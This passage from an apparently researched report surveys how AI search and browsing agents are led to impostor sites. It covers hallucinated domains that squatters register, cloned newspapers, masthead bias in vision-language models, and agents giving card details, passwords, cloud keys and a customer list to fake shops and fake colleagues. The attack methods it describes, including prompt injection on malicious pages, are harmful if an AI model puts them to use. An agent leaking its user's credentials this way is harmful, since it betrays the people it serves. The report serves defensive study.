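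The failure to find a case is only weak evidence that there are none. Doppelganger's operators have shown different pages to different visitors, and Endless Mayfly's operators deleted articles once they had spread. An auditor could catch a chatbot using a fake article only by asking the right question while the article was online, and only if the chatbot's search system was one of the visitors that could see it.

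The people behind Doppelganger appear to be interested in chatbots. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from Social Design Agency, dated May 2023 to April 2026. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks, partly to influence what chatbots tell people about politics. These sources would be invented, so an agent could read their addresses correctly and still have no reason to reject them.

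A user who sees that an answer cites a sanctioned Russian outlet can discount it, but an answer that credits a clone's article to Le Parisien would give the user a reason to believe it. Experiments with mastheads test whether the outlet's name has the same effect on the model. An auditor looking for such citations would need to record each citation's URL, because the clone would appear as Le Parisien in a list of outlet names.

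## How does an agent end up at a lookalike address?

The people who ran Endless Mayfly and Doppelganger used fake accounts, private messages and advertisements to bring readers to their cloned newspapers. An impostor can reach a browsing agent in similar ways, because agents follow search results and open links in messages. Even without a lure, an agent can go to the wrong address if its model generates an incorrect URL for a brand's website.

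### Addresses from the model's memory

A language model can write a web address without looking it up. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test in which the security company asked a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, in plain words a user might choose, where to log in to 50 brands. Over several rounds, the model gave 131 different hostnames on 97 domains. Of those domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or empty, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

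In Netcraft's breakdown, 33 of the 97 domains the model gave, or 34 percent, were outside the brand's control. Each domain counts once, however often the model gave it, so the breakdown doesn't support Netcraft's claims that 34 percent of the hostnames were outside the brand's control and that the model was right two thirds of the time. If the model named the correct site 20 times and an invented one once, the count would be one right and one wrong. The error rate per answer was probably lower than 34 percent. The breakdown lists no phishing sites among the 33, although an impostor could have registered any that had no owner. The model did worse on credit unions and regional banks than on global companies, perhaps because they appear less often in its training data.

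In September 2026, Chiba and colleagues asked five open models to name the official domains of 64 brands, most of them technology companies. The models got between 54 and 61 right. The smallest model declined to answer for ten brands, while the others sometimes named a different domain. Every model gave the same answers when asked again, so an impostor who found one of these mistakes could expect the model to repeat it under the same settings.

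*Phantom Squatting* (June 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines mistakes that an impostor could exploit. Unit 42 asked two small, inexpensive models from 2025 a total of 685,339 questions about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million different addresses. About 37 percent of them (809,455) led nowhere, and threat-intelligence services had already flagged 0.6 percent (13,229) as malicious. The questions deliberately exploited known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to go along with a false premise, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

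In half of the dead addresses, the model had invented only a path on a real domain, and in another 39.5 percent only a subdomain. An impostor cannot register either, so these addresses were harmless. The danger came from the remaining 10.8 percent, about 87,630 addresses, where the model had invented a domain that nobody owned.

Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, but the 87,630 addresses in this breakdown can contain at most that many domains. Either the total is too high or the team sorted the addresses differently from how it describes. Even 87,630 domains would still mean up to 96 names per brand, from only two models.

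The team then watched for new registrations of the invented names. It reports 18 to 51 days' warning before attackers registered them, though the cases it lists range from 23 to 51 days. In the longest case, the models had produced a domain for a national postal service's app by 18 February 2026. On 10 April somebody registered it and put up a copy of the postal service's site that offered a malicious Android app. The warning is useful because a blocklist cannot already include a domain registered an hour ago.

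These cases are weaker evidence that attackers got the names from a model. Several of the names are a brand plus an ordinary word, a form combosquatters have used for years, so a person and a model could easily arrive at the same one independently. In one case, someone had registered a lookalike of a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. People would also register some names on such a long list by chance. None of the cases includes a visitor sent to the site by a model. Unit 42 argues that agents are at greater risk than people, because an agent may fetch an address it has just invented without a person looking at it first.

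Models with access to a search engine still invent addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links that models and research agents gave as sources in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Between 3 and 13 percent had probably never existed, since the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no record of them. Research agents, which collect many sources for one answer, invented links at higher rates than models with a search tool.

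When Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1 percent. But this check doesn't protect against impersonation, because an invented domain will work once an impostor registers it and puts up a page.

### Search results and advertisements

When an agent searches for a brand's site, where it ends up depends on which results the search returns and which of those the model uses. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined both steps in seven AI search products, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Grok. They collected known malicious sites, checked them by hand and sampled 100. A language model extracted five keywords from each site, and the researchers searched for them first as a list and then as a question.

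Of the responses, 47 percent contained a malicious address somewhere, and 34 percent cited one directly in the answer. The queries covered ordinary subjects such as Chrome, Netflix and cryptocurrency exchanges, but each came from the text of a malicious page. This made that page easier to find, so a typical user would probably see fewer bad links.

The products differed most in what share of the malicious addresses they retrieved ended up in their answers. ChatGPT Search retrieved about three per keyword query, more than most of the others, but used only 13 percent of them. Perplexity used 71 percent of those it retrieved. A product can therefore keep many malicious addresses out of its answers even when its search is poor at excluding them.

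In a follow-up with 40 queries, Google and Bing returned malicious addresses more often than any of the seven AI products. This comparison favours the AI products, because Luo and colleagues had already reported the malicious addresses they found to the products' makers, who had begun to respond. The researchers also got Perplexity, running on eight different models, to describe phishing sites as official.

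*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a more recent test, in which the company Podqi used questions that shoppers might ask and covered 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57 percent recommended it and 9 percent warned against it. "Risky" here includes sellers of knockoffs, so the share that impersonated a brand is presumably lower. These percentages are a better guide to what a shopping agent would encounter than the 47 percent from Luo and colleagues, because the questions did not come from malicious pages. Smaller brands fared worst, as in the test of recalled addresses.

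Landymore also mentions that the scam-checking service Ask Silver caught ChatGPT recommending clones of well-known shops that had closed. When a shop has closed, a search engine has no genuine site to rank above the fake. *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026), from the security company ESET New Zealand, reports that ChatGPT linked to imitation login pages and other sites that the company had already classed as unsafe. It gives no rate, so it confirms only that the problem still existed in September 2026.

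The harm from a bad search result depends on the model. *SafeSearch* (2026) ran 300 tests in which 17 models encountered unreliable search results. In one setting, the worst model gave unsafe answers 90.5 percent of the time. Reminding the models to be careful did not reliably help. The tests covered five kinds of risk, including misinformation and prompt injection, so the 90.5 percent figure is not specific to impersonation.

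An impostor can also buy ads to reach users. Tom's Guide's *Security researchers discover fake ChatGPT ads that trick you into downloading malware* describes ads that deceived people, but does not indicate how often an agent would click on one.

### Links that somebody else supplies

An agent may also find a link on a site it has good reason to visit. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. According to *Phishing for Agents*, a summary of the research, the team wrote Reddit posts about a product, with a link to a website it controlled. When asked where to buy the product, agents including Anthropic's Computer Use found the posts and followed the link.

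Once on the malicious site, the agents gave away card details in all ten trials. But the site contained instructions aimed at the agents, so this result is mainly about prompt injection. It also doesn't show how often an agent that saw the posts would follow the link, since the count begins when the agent reaches the site.

Sometimes the impostor's page is on a trusted platform. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, describes attackers who used ChatGPT's feature for building custom chatbots to create a page with a name that sounded like an OpenAI product. The page was on the real ChatGPT website, so anyone who checked its address would have correctly found that it belonged to OpenAI. The page sent visitors to a fake security check elsewhere, which tricked them into installing malware.

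Netcraft found a similar case in search. When asked for Wells Fargo's login page, Perplexity put a fake one at the top of its answer. The page was on Google Sites, a free service that hosts users' pages at a Google address. An agent that checked only the domain's reputation would have accepted the page, because the registrable domain was google.com. To reject it, the agent would have had to check whether the domain belonged to Wells Fargo. Luo and colleagues removed pages on otherwise harmless domains from their sample, so their results don't cover such cases.

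A link in an email or chat message can be harder for an agent to refuse, because the user may have told it to deal with that message. AI search products handled addresses less carefully when they came from the user. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, Grok listed 49 malicious addresses among its sources but did not use them in its answers. When the researchers submitted those addresses as queries, Grok cited 48 of them in its answers, with or without a warning.

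### Judging an address before opening it

An agent could still avoid the impostor if the model recognised a bad address from its text. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61,845 disguised addresses. Each combined the domain of a real malicious website with misleading text in the parts of the address that a site's owner can fill in freely. Twelve models had to decide whether to accept an address for an everyday task, such as tracking a parcel or finding a concert.

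The models accepted between 32.9 and 99.9 percent of the addresses, depending on the model, even though their instructions included a warning about possible attacks. They accepted 71.5 percent of the addresses whose wording presented them as the service the user wanted, and 60.9 percent of those that contained the name of a well-known site.

The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The lowest acceptance rates also make the most cautious models look weaker than they were at first, because when a model rejected nearly all the addresses for a task, Kong and colleagues rewrote them so that more got through. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only about 14 percent before the rewriting and 32.9 percent after it. However, the scores cover only malicious addresses, so a model could do well by rejecting everything, including genuine sites.

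Three of the same researchers had earlier helped test groups of cooperating agents. In Kong, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, a dishonest agent recommended a malicious link and another agent had to rate its risk. The main experiment covered 11 types of link, each with no defence and with three different defences. Overall, 66.1 percent of attempts succeeded. The rate was 85.8 percent for misspelled domain names and averaged 55.5 percent for links disguised in the subdomain, path or parameters.

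One of the 11 types was a plain link to an unfamiliar domain, and it succeeded 77.5 percent of the time. The model in this experiment, GPT-4o-mini, evidently accepted most links whether or not they imitated anyone, so these figures are weak evidence that the disguises worked. Other models were more cautious. In a further comparison, the success rate was 93.7 percent against GPT-4o-mini and 27.3 percent against Alibaba's Qwen-Plus.

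### Names that vouch for themselves

To measure the effect of a misleading word, researchers have to compare a domain name that contains it with a similar one that doesn't, as Chiba and colleagues did in ClaimMirage. They studied a security program that shows a model a single domain name, without the web page or registration record, and asks whether to raise an alert. The attacker chooses the name and can include a claim about the domain, such as the word "official".

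The researchers made up a suspicious name for each of 64 brands by combining a misspelling of the brand with some ordinary words. They then added one of ten claims, five that the name was not dangerous and five that somebody had approved it. They matched each claim with a control word that had the same number of letters and hyphens but was unrelated to safety or approval. The controls for the "not dangerous" claims were also denials, but of something unrelated to security.

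Each word appeared in two positions, inside the registrable domain and as a subdomain. Adding some further neutral words, the unaltered name and the brand's real domain brought the total to 54 names per brand. The researchers also used 18 versions of the prompt, which differed in the wording of the task, whether they supplied the brand and its official domain, and whether the name appeared whole or in labelled parts. Five open models judged every combination twice, for a total of 622,080 judgments (5 × 64 × 18 × 54 × 2).

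The main measure is the difference in alert rates between controls and claims. For each brand *b*, let *a(b, claim)* be the share of ten judgments (five claims, two rounds) in which the model raised an alert, and *a(b, control)* the same share for the matched controls. The gap is the average of *a(b, control)* − *a(b, claim)* over the 64 brands, in percentage points. A positive gap means the claims helped the attacker.

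In one setting, the prompt gave the brand's official domain, and none of the names matched it. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B raised alerts for 90.2 percent of the control names but only 44.8 percent of the names that contained a denial of danger. The alert rate was higher for the control names for 62 of the 64 brands and equal for the other two. Google's Gemma 3 27B showed no effect in the same setting because it raised an alert for every name.

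The table gives the gap for all five models, with denials inside the registrable domain and the same task wording throughout.

| Model | Gap when the prompt gives the brand and its official domain | Gap when it gives neither |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.7 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 32.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.2 | −1.4 |

Gemma 27B's resistance depended on having the official domain, since its gap rose to 32.7 points without it. Llama's gap shrank without the official domain, but this was not an improvement, because Llama then raised alerts for only 15.9 percent of the control names, which left few alerts for the claims to prevent.

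An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed Llama's weakness. In the setting with the 45.3-point gap, Llama flagged all 64 unaltered suspicious names and none of the brands' real domains, so a test of only those two groups would have given it a perfect score.

Claims of approval often made models more likely to raise an alert. When Llama had neither the brand nor its official domain, such claims raised its alert rate from 32.3 to 98.0 percent. Defenders cannot rely on this effect, because it varied with the model, the prompt and the particular word.

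The matched controls also prevented a false conclusion. In one comparison, a denial appeared to reduce alerts by 73.4 points relative to a neutral word, but it slightly increased them relative to its matched control, which denied something harmless. Nearly all of the apparent effect therefore came from something the two denials shared rather than from the claim of safety.

Splitting the name into labelled parts didn't reliably fix the problem. It removed Llama's gap for claims in the subdomain and reduced its gap for claims in the registrable domain from 45.3 to 19.8 points. But it increased Gemma 12B's gap for claims in the registrable domain from 23.8 to 51.9 points.

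Chiba and colleagues tested only artificial names with one basic pattern, on five open models that judged alerts and did not browse. They don't claim to have measured how often a real attack would succeed, but their results show that giving a model the right domain is not enough to make it rely on that domain.

### Why an exact comparison is different

When the prompt included the official domain, the model had both pieces of text a program would need to compare registrable domains exactly. Such a program would have rejected every name the researchers made up, with or without a claim.

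An attacker cannot change this result by adding words to the address. The program discards any words in the subdomain or path before comparing, and words in the registrable domain are part of a string that already fails to match.

The model had to judge whether the name was likely to be deceptive, so it could treat any word in the name as evidence, including words the attacker had put there. A program that only checks the domain against a brand's list avoids this problem, but it will reject a genuine second domain that is missing from the list, such as the separate one PayPal used for its prepaid cards. The program also has to know which brand to check, which the researchers supplied in these tests.

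The official domain has to come from somewhere other than the model's memory, such as an allowlist that the agent's developer maintains. Suppose the model invents a domain for ExampleCorp, and an impostor has registered it. If the program compares the page's domain with the invented one, the two will match and the agent will accept the impostor's site.

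## Do models believe a news page because of its masthead?

In experiments, the name and logo on a news page strongly affect whether a model calls the page credible, sometimes more than the quality of the article's sourcing does. But search agents also accept false articles that carry no famous name, so a copied masthead is only one reason an agent might repeat a story from a cloned newspaper page.

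### One article under eight mastheads

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They wrote six neutral articles on subjects such as batteries, coral and railways, turned each into a screenshot of a news page, and varied the outlet's name at the top. Four of the eight outlets had high credibility ratings (The New York Times, Reuters, The Guardian and the BBC) and four had lower ones (the Daily Mail, the Daily Mirror, The Sun and the National Enquirer). In another version of the test, the page showed the outlet's real logo and hid the separate name.

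The researchers asked the model whether each page was a credible, trustworthy news source and told it to answer yes or no. Before a model picks a word, it gives every possible word a score. Liao and Cao subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes":

*c* = *z*(yes) − *z*(no)

This difference is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of yes over no. If yes and no are the only possible answers, the probability of yes is 1/(1 + e^(−*c*)). A score of 0 means yes has a 50 percent probability, and each additional point multiplies the odds of yes by about 2.7.

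The table gives the average scores from the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with the corresponding probabilities.

| Outlet | Score with name | Probability of yes | Score with logo | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | +6.32 | 99.8% | +4.76 | 99.2% |
| Reuters | +5.80 | 99.7% | +6.00 | 99.8% |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | 98.8% | +4.63 | 99.0% |
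| BBC | +3.91 | 98.0% | +5.92 | 99.7% |
| Daily Mail | +1.48 | 81% | −0.12 | 47% |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | 74% | +0.94 | 72% |
| The Sun | −0.66 | 34% | −0.67 | 34% |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | 1% | −1.08 | 25% |

The logo alone was therefore enough to separate the two groups of outlets. Liao and Cao say the logos contain no readable brand text, but the BBC's logo is its three letters, so the model may have read the name. This matters for explaining how the model recognises an outlet, but it matters little for impersonation, because a clone can copy both the name and the logo.

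The layout also varied with the masthead, since the four higher-rated outlets always appeared in a broadsheet layout and the other four in a tabloid layout. Without any masthead, the model scored the broadsheet layout about one point higher than the tabloid one. Layout therefore probably explains only a small part of the 10.91-point difference between The New York Times and the National Enquirer.

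The model's ranking largely agreed with that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news outlets (rank correlation 0.88). This figure is imprecise because it covers only eight outlets, and most of the agreement comes from the division into two groups. The model ranked the three British tabloids in the reverse of the service's order.

A bigger reservation is that the question asked about the source, so anyone who knew the reputation of The New York Times could reasonably answer it from the masthead. When Liao and Cao tried four other wordings, the masthead still mattered, but the gap between the highest and lowest outlets shrank from 10.92 points to between 3.30 and 4.58. The 99.8 and 1 percent figures therefore apply only to the original wording.

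The effect appeared on real pages as well as artificial ones. In tests with real screenshots from seven of the outlets' websites, scores spanned 9.25 points, and the outlets ranked in nearly the same order. The effect also persisted when the researchers translated the articles and the question into Spanish and Chinese.

### A trusted name over a badly sourced article

Liao and Cao also tested whether an article's text could outweigh its masthead. They wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one citing named people and public records and the other using anonymous sources and sensational language.

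| Masthead | Well-sourced text | Text with warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated outlets | +4.87 (99%) | +1.58 (83%) |
| Lower-rated outlets | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1%) |

The model still favoured yes for a badly sourced article under a trusted name, and no for a well-sourced article under a distrusted one. On average, changing the masthead moved the score by 5.83 points and changing the sourcing moved it by 3.25. The researchers call the ratio of these effects the Source-Override Index:

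index = |effect of the cue| / |effect of the content|

The index here is 1.79, and any value above 1 means the cue had more effect than the content. The figure depends on the contrasts the researchers chose. Outlets with more similar reputations would give a lower index, as would articles with more serious flaws. Because both versions contained the same facts, the test doesn't show that a masthead can make a model believe a false claim.

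The model could assess an article's sourcing but gave it less weight than the outlet's name when judging credibility. When the researchers asked whether an article cited specific sources, records or figures, the model's answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the masthead.

### Addresses, authors and layouts in seven models

CueTrust, the benchmark Liao and Cao built from these tests, applies the same index to other cues. In the address test, they drew a browser bar with the real domain of either The New York Times or InfoWars above a page with a generic masthead. The author test compared a well-known journalist's byline with an anonymous contributor's. The layout test compared a broadsheet page with a social media post, and the expert test compared a named expert in the text with an anonymous source.

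The second column below gives the difference between the highest and lowest scores among the eight outlets. The other columns give the index for each cue.

| Model | Spread between outlets | Masthead | Address | Author | Layout | Expert in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| InternVL3-2B | 2.17 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.12 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.87 | 3.44 | 1.93 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
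| LLaVA-OV-7B | 2.27 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.90 | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| InternVL3-8B | 4.62 | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| InternVL3-14B | 12.89 | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The masthead outweighed the sourcing in five of the seven models and the web address did in four, but author names and experts did not in any. Layout came close to outweighing the sourcing in LLaVA and slightly outweighed it in InternVL3-2B, so the researchers' conclusion that layout does not override content fits the larger models better than the smaller ones. They did not test a copy of a particular newspaper's layout, which might identify the newspaper as a generic broadsheet layout cannot.

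Liao and Cao report that the masthead effect grows with model size, because larger models tended to separate the outlets more widely (a rank correlation of 0.93 between size and spread). Their warning that raw scores are not comparable between models weakens this conclusion. The masthead index, which allows for differences in scoring scale, fell from 3.44 to 1.79 between the two Qwen models and changed little across the three InternVL models. Larger models may distinguish more sharply between outlets but also respond more to the sourcing.

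All seven models are small open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers acknowledge that they tested few models and outlets and used mostly artificial pages. We can't tell from this table how strongly a masthead would affect the much larger models in commercial browsing agents.

### How the model can be made to rely on it less

Liao and Cao tested where in the main model the masthead took effect. The model has 28 layers, or successive steps of computation. Liao and Cao ran it on an article under the Daily Mail's name, then copied its internal state at one layer into a run on the same article under the National Enquirer's name. Copying any of the first 18 layers hardly changed the score. Copying layer 19 closed 37 percent of the gap between the two pages' scores, and copying layer 21 closed 85 percent. The researchers found a similar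 pattern in InternVL3-8B.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into simpler components, to find a component associated with low credibility. They added this component to the model's internal state while the model processed pages from the higher-rated outlets. This technique, called steering, reduced the gap between the two groups on badly sourced articles by 41 percent, from 5.79 to 3.44 points. The model's probability of answering yes for a badly sourced article from a trusted outlet dropped from 83 to 32 percent, and the model kept three quarters of its sensitivity to sourcing.

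Changing this internal signal changed the model's answer, which is good evidence that the model uses it. Prompting the model to weigh only the article's evidence and ignore the outlet worked better as a practical remedy, cutting the gap by 89 percent. Both methods reduce the model's trust in a famous name without helping it determine whether the name is genuine.

### Outlet names in text

Other researchers have found similar preferences in tests without images. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 language models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet labels, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially larger ones, consistently favoured some outlets over others.

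The same team then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same story. The models had to choose one of three articles. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Because these articles also differed in content and style, the result is stronger evidence that labels matter in practice than the result from the matched pairs.

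Telling models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it. This seems to conflict with the 89 percent reduction that Liao and Cao achieved with a prompt, but their prompt also told the model to use the evidence in the article instead of the outlet's name. The models and tasks differed too, so the wording may not fully explain the different results.

Khan and colleagues also replaced outlets' names with their web addresses and social media handles. Many models ranked the outlets similarly in each form, as long as the address or handle resembled the name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name but only 53 percent under its shortened X handle. The researchers warn that impostors could exploit this reliance on resemblance, but they tested only the outlets' own addresses and handles.

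Models may trust a newspaper's name even when they don't know the outlet. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented newspapers with typical titles and fictional place names, along with government agencies, individuals and social media users. They gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about a fictional person or thing, each from a different source. Eleven of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users, and the overall ranking was government first and newspapers second. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports a single similar case, in which Meta's Llama 3.3 gave an unfamiliar domain a medium rating because its name sounded like a local newspaper's, although it wasn't one.

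Repetition reversed the preference for institutions. When Schuster and colleagues repeated a social media user's claim without adding evidence, all 13 models switched to favouring it over a government source's claim.

Source preferences also affect what agents choose in live searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, as the models searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers first identified which websites each model preferred or avoided when items met the same requirements. They then paired equally suitable items, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and swapped the site names and addresses.

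In every category, every model favored the same item more when it had a preferred site's label, by 19 to 65 percentage points for products and 2.5 to 24 points for hotels. When the researchers hid all information about the source and then restored it in stages, the address alone accounted for over 80 percent of the increase in preference in nine of the eleven models they compared. Some of these models are much more recent than those in the masthead tests, but the study did not cover news, and every address belonged to a real, known website.

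Song and colleagues also suggest how such preferences might arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labeled with an invented shop. In one version, the better product came from a particular shop 80 percent of the time. After this training, the models chose that shop's product 70 to 75 percent of the time when both products were equally good. Models might similarly learn to favor an outlet whose articles were usually reliable in training, though nobody has shown that the preference for The New York Times began this way.

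### False pages without a famous name

Rating a page's credibility is different from telling a user something false. Tests of search agents measure whether they tell users something false, but the pages in these tests do not copy a known newspaper.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small artificial internets with 77 websites and 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events. Six OpenAI models had to answer questions by searching them. In half the runs, the researchers put one false but plausible article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent and GPT-4o's from 27.2 to 3.8 percent, although other articles contained correct information.

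GPT-5 averaged 6.6 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.5 without it, so it did not search more when it met the conflict. Ordinary care was enough to answer the questions, since people using the same search system were right 93 percent of the time with the false article and 98 percent without it, in a small sample from one of the four artificial internets.

The websites were invented, so the models could not have learned their reputations in training. A convincing article ranked first was enough to mislead them. An agent that repeats a story from a cloned newspaper may therefore have believed it for reasons unrelated to the masthead. The only way to find out is to test the agent with the same story under an unknown name.

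*SafeSearch* measures something similar by adding one unreliable page to the end of a list of real search results. The researchers kept only tests in which such a page had already misled a small baseline model, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for randomly chosen pages. They warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often agents fail in real use.

In *SafeSearch*, GPT-4.1-mini failed 90.5 percent of the time when it received one fixed set of search results, 77.8 percent when it chose its own searches, and 57.4 percent in a system that broke the question into several searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 4.6 percent of tests when it chose its own searches. Of the five kinds of unreliable content, misinformation misled models most often. When GPT-5 chose its own searches, it never followed an injected command but still fell for other kinds of unreliable content, which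 suggests that training a model to ignore commands on web pages does not teach it to doubt their claims.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to impersonation. Its framework, SearchGEO, tests whether an agent will recommend a product or service promoted by manipulated search results. In one type of test, the researchers replaced the first result with a page from an invented institution, with fabricated credentials and academic formatting. They asked each of 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology.

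On average, the models made the false recommendation in 14.2 percent of these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini never did so for any invented institution, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 27.3 percent of the tests. An official appearance can therefore mislead some recent models. Across all types of manipulation, the rates ranged from 0 to 31.4 percent.

The average rate rose to 37.2 percent when three pages supported the same recommendation and two of them cited the others. Doppelganger's clones cited one another in much the same way. In another test with Gemini 3 Flash, adding distinct sources increased the success rate, but repeating one source did not. Schuster and colleagues had found that repetition alone could sway a model, but their models had to choose between two bare facts. An agent in SearchGEO could compare whole pages or ignore the repeated one.

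The software around the model also affected failure rates. Running Gemini 3 Flash in OpenClaw, a publicly available agent program, raised its failure rate on invented institutions by 31.8 percentage points. The same change lowered the rate for two other models, so a result for one model does not hold for every product that uses it.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) separates a source's authority from its format. Across six combinations of research agent and model, agents adopted false conclusions 61.0 percent of the time from high-authority sources and 46.2 percent from low-authority ones. By format, the rate was 61.0 percent for material presented as academic papers, 53.0 percent for blogs, and 44.0 percent for news articles. Looking like a news article evidently does not persuade these agents by itself. A famous outlet's name might make an article more persuasive, but these figures do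 not isolate that effect.

### From these results to a cloned newspaper

A cloned newspaper can mislead an agent's user only if the agent finds the page, accepts its story and repeats it, probably with the newspaper's name attached. The experiments cover parts of this sequence.

| Test | Whose name appears | Address in view | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Cao, masthead | A real outlet's | None | Credibility rating |
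| Liao and Cao, address | A generic masthead | A real outlet's | Credibility rating |
| Khan and colleagues | A real outlet's | None, or the outlet's own | Choice between articles |
| Song and colleagues | A real shop's or other site's | That site's own | Choice between search results |
| Chen and colleagues | An invented institution's | An invented one | False recommendation |
| Shah and Ozgur | An invented website's | An invented one | Correct or false answer |
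| Chiba and colleagues | A brand's, within a domain name | An artificial lookalike, with no page | Decision to raise an alert |

The masthead tests show that a copied identity can deceive a model that sees only the page. Liao and Cao put the New York Times name on articles the newspaper had not published, and the model still rated them as credible. A faithful clone would probably get a similar rating from the same model.

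The masthead tests don't directly show that an agent would believe the story, because the models rated a source and could not search for other coverage. An agent might notice that no other outlet reports the event, although the search experiments suggest that many agents would not look. The agents that repeated false claims got them from invented sources, so those results can't show how much a famous masthead would add.

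None of these experiments tested what an agent tells the user about the news when a page has both a copied masthead and a lookalike address. Ahmed and colleagues showed agents impostor pages along with their addresses, but they measured whether the agents submitted account details.

The existing results also leave it unclear whether a lookalike address would undermine the masthead. In InternVL3-14B, the address had more than three times the effect of the article's sourcing, while the masthead had 1.3 times the effect. But that test compared a respected newspaper's address with a notorious conspiracy site's. A lookalike domain has neither reputation, and the model may not recognise that it belongs to someone other than the publisher it imitates.

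The address might even make the masthead more convincing. Khan and colleagues found that models treat an outlet's name and address similarly when the two look similar, and lookalike domains are designed to resemble the outlet's name. Making models suspicious of every unfamiliar address would not solve the problem, because an agent could then reject a newspaper's genuine second site. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026), models working from memory classified 74 to 92 percent of brands' own domains as belonging to someone else.

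To find out whether a masthead makes an agent believe a news page, researchers would have to give the agent the same false article at the same lookalike address, once under a copied masthead and once under an invented one. Comparing the results would show how much the copied name adds to the agent's belief. They would also have to repeat the test with the address hidden, to see whether the agent uses the address, which could reveal that the page is fake.

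## Do agents give passwords and money to impostor sites?

In tests, agents have given both passwords and money to impostor sites, at rates from a few percent to nearly every attempt. The rate depends on the model, on whether the agent knows the real site's address, and on whether anything besides the address looks wrong. Researchers can measure this more directly than whether an agent believes a news story, because they can give the agent made-up account details and record where it sends them.

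### Demonstrations by security companies

In August 2025, Guardio's *Scamlexity* described two old scams that the security company had tried on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can click, fill in forms and shop for its user. For one, the team had an AI website builder make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and asked the agent for an Apple Watch. In at least one run, the agent put the watch in the cart and filled in the saved address and card details without asking. In other runs, it refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio doesn't say how many runs ended each way, so the test shows that Comet could pay an impostor shop but not how often it would.

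Comet was more cautious when journalists tried ordinary purchases. It filled a cart but would not check out with payment details, according to iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*. Some of Guardio's own runs ended the same way, so the two accounts are compatible.

For the other scam, Guardio sent an email made to look as if it came from an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo, with a link to a real phishing page. Comet opened the link, asked the user to enter their login, and helped fill in the form. The user may still type the password, but the agent has presented the page as legitimate, and the user has never seen the sender's address.

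*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the security company Varonis, reports four tests of an email agent that Varonis built in OpenClaw and ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The agent did fairly well with websites. On a fake gift-card site, it entered invented details instead of the real ones it had, and recognised the site as phishing when the site rejected them. With added safety instructions, it refused at once. It also checked where the login for a malicious app would send the data, and stopped before giving the app access to a Google account.

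Even with safety instructions, the agent did badly when an impostor posed as a colleague. It sent cloud access keys and database passwords to someone who wrote from an outside Gmail account under a team leader's name. In another test, it sent a similar impostor a list of 247 customers.

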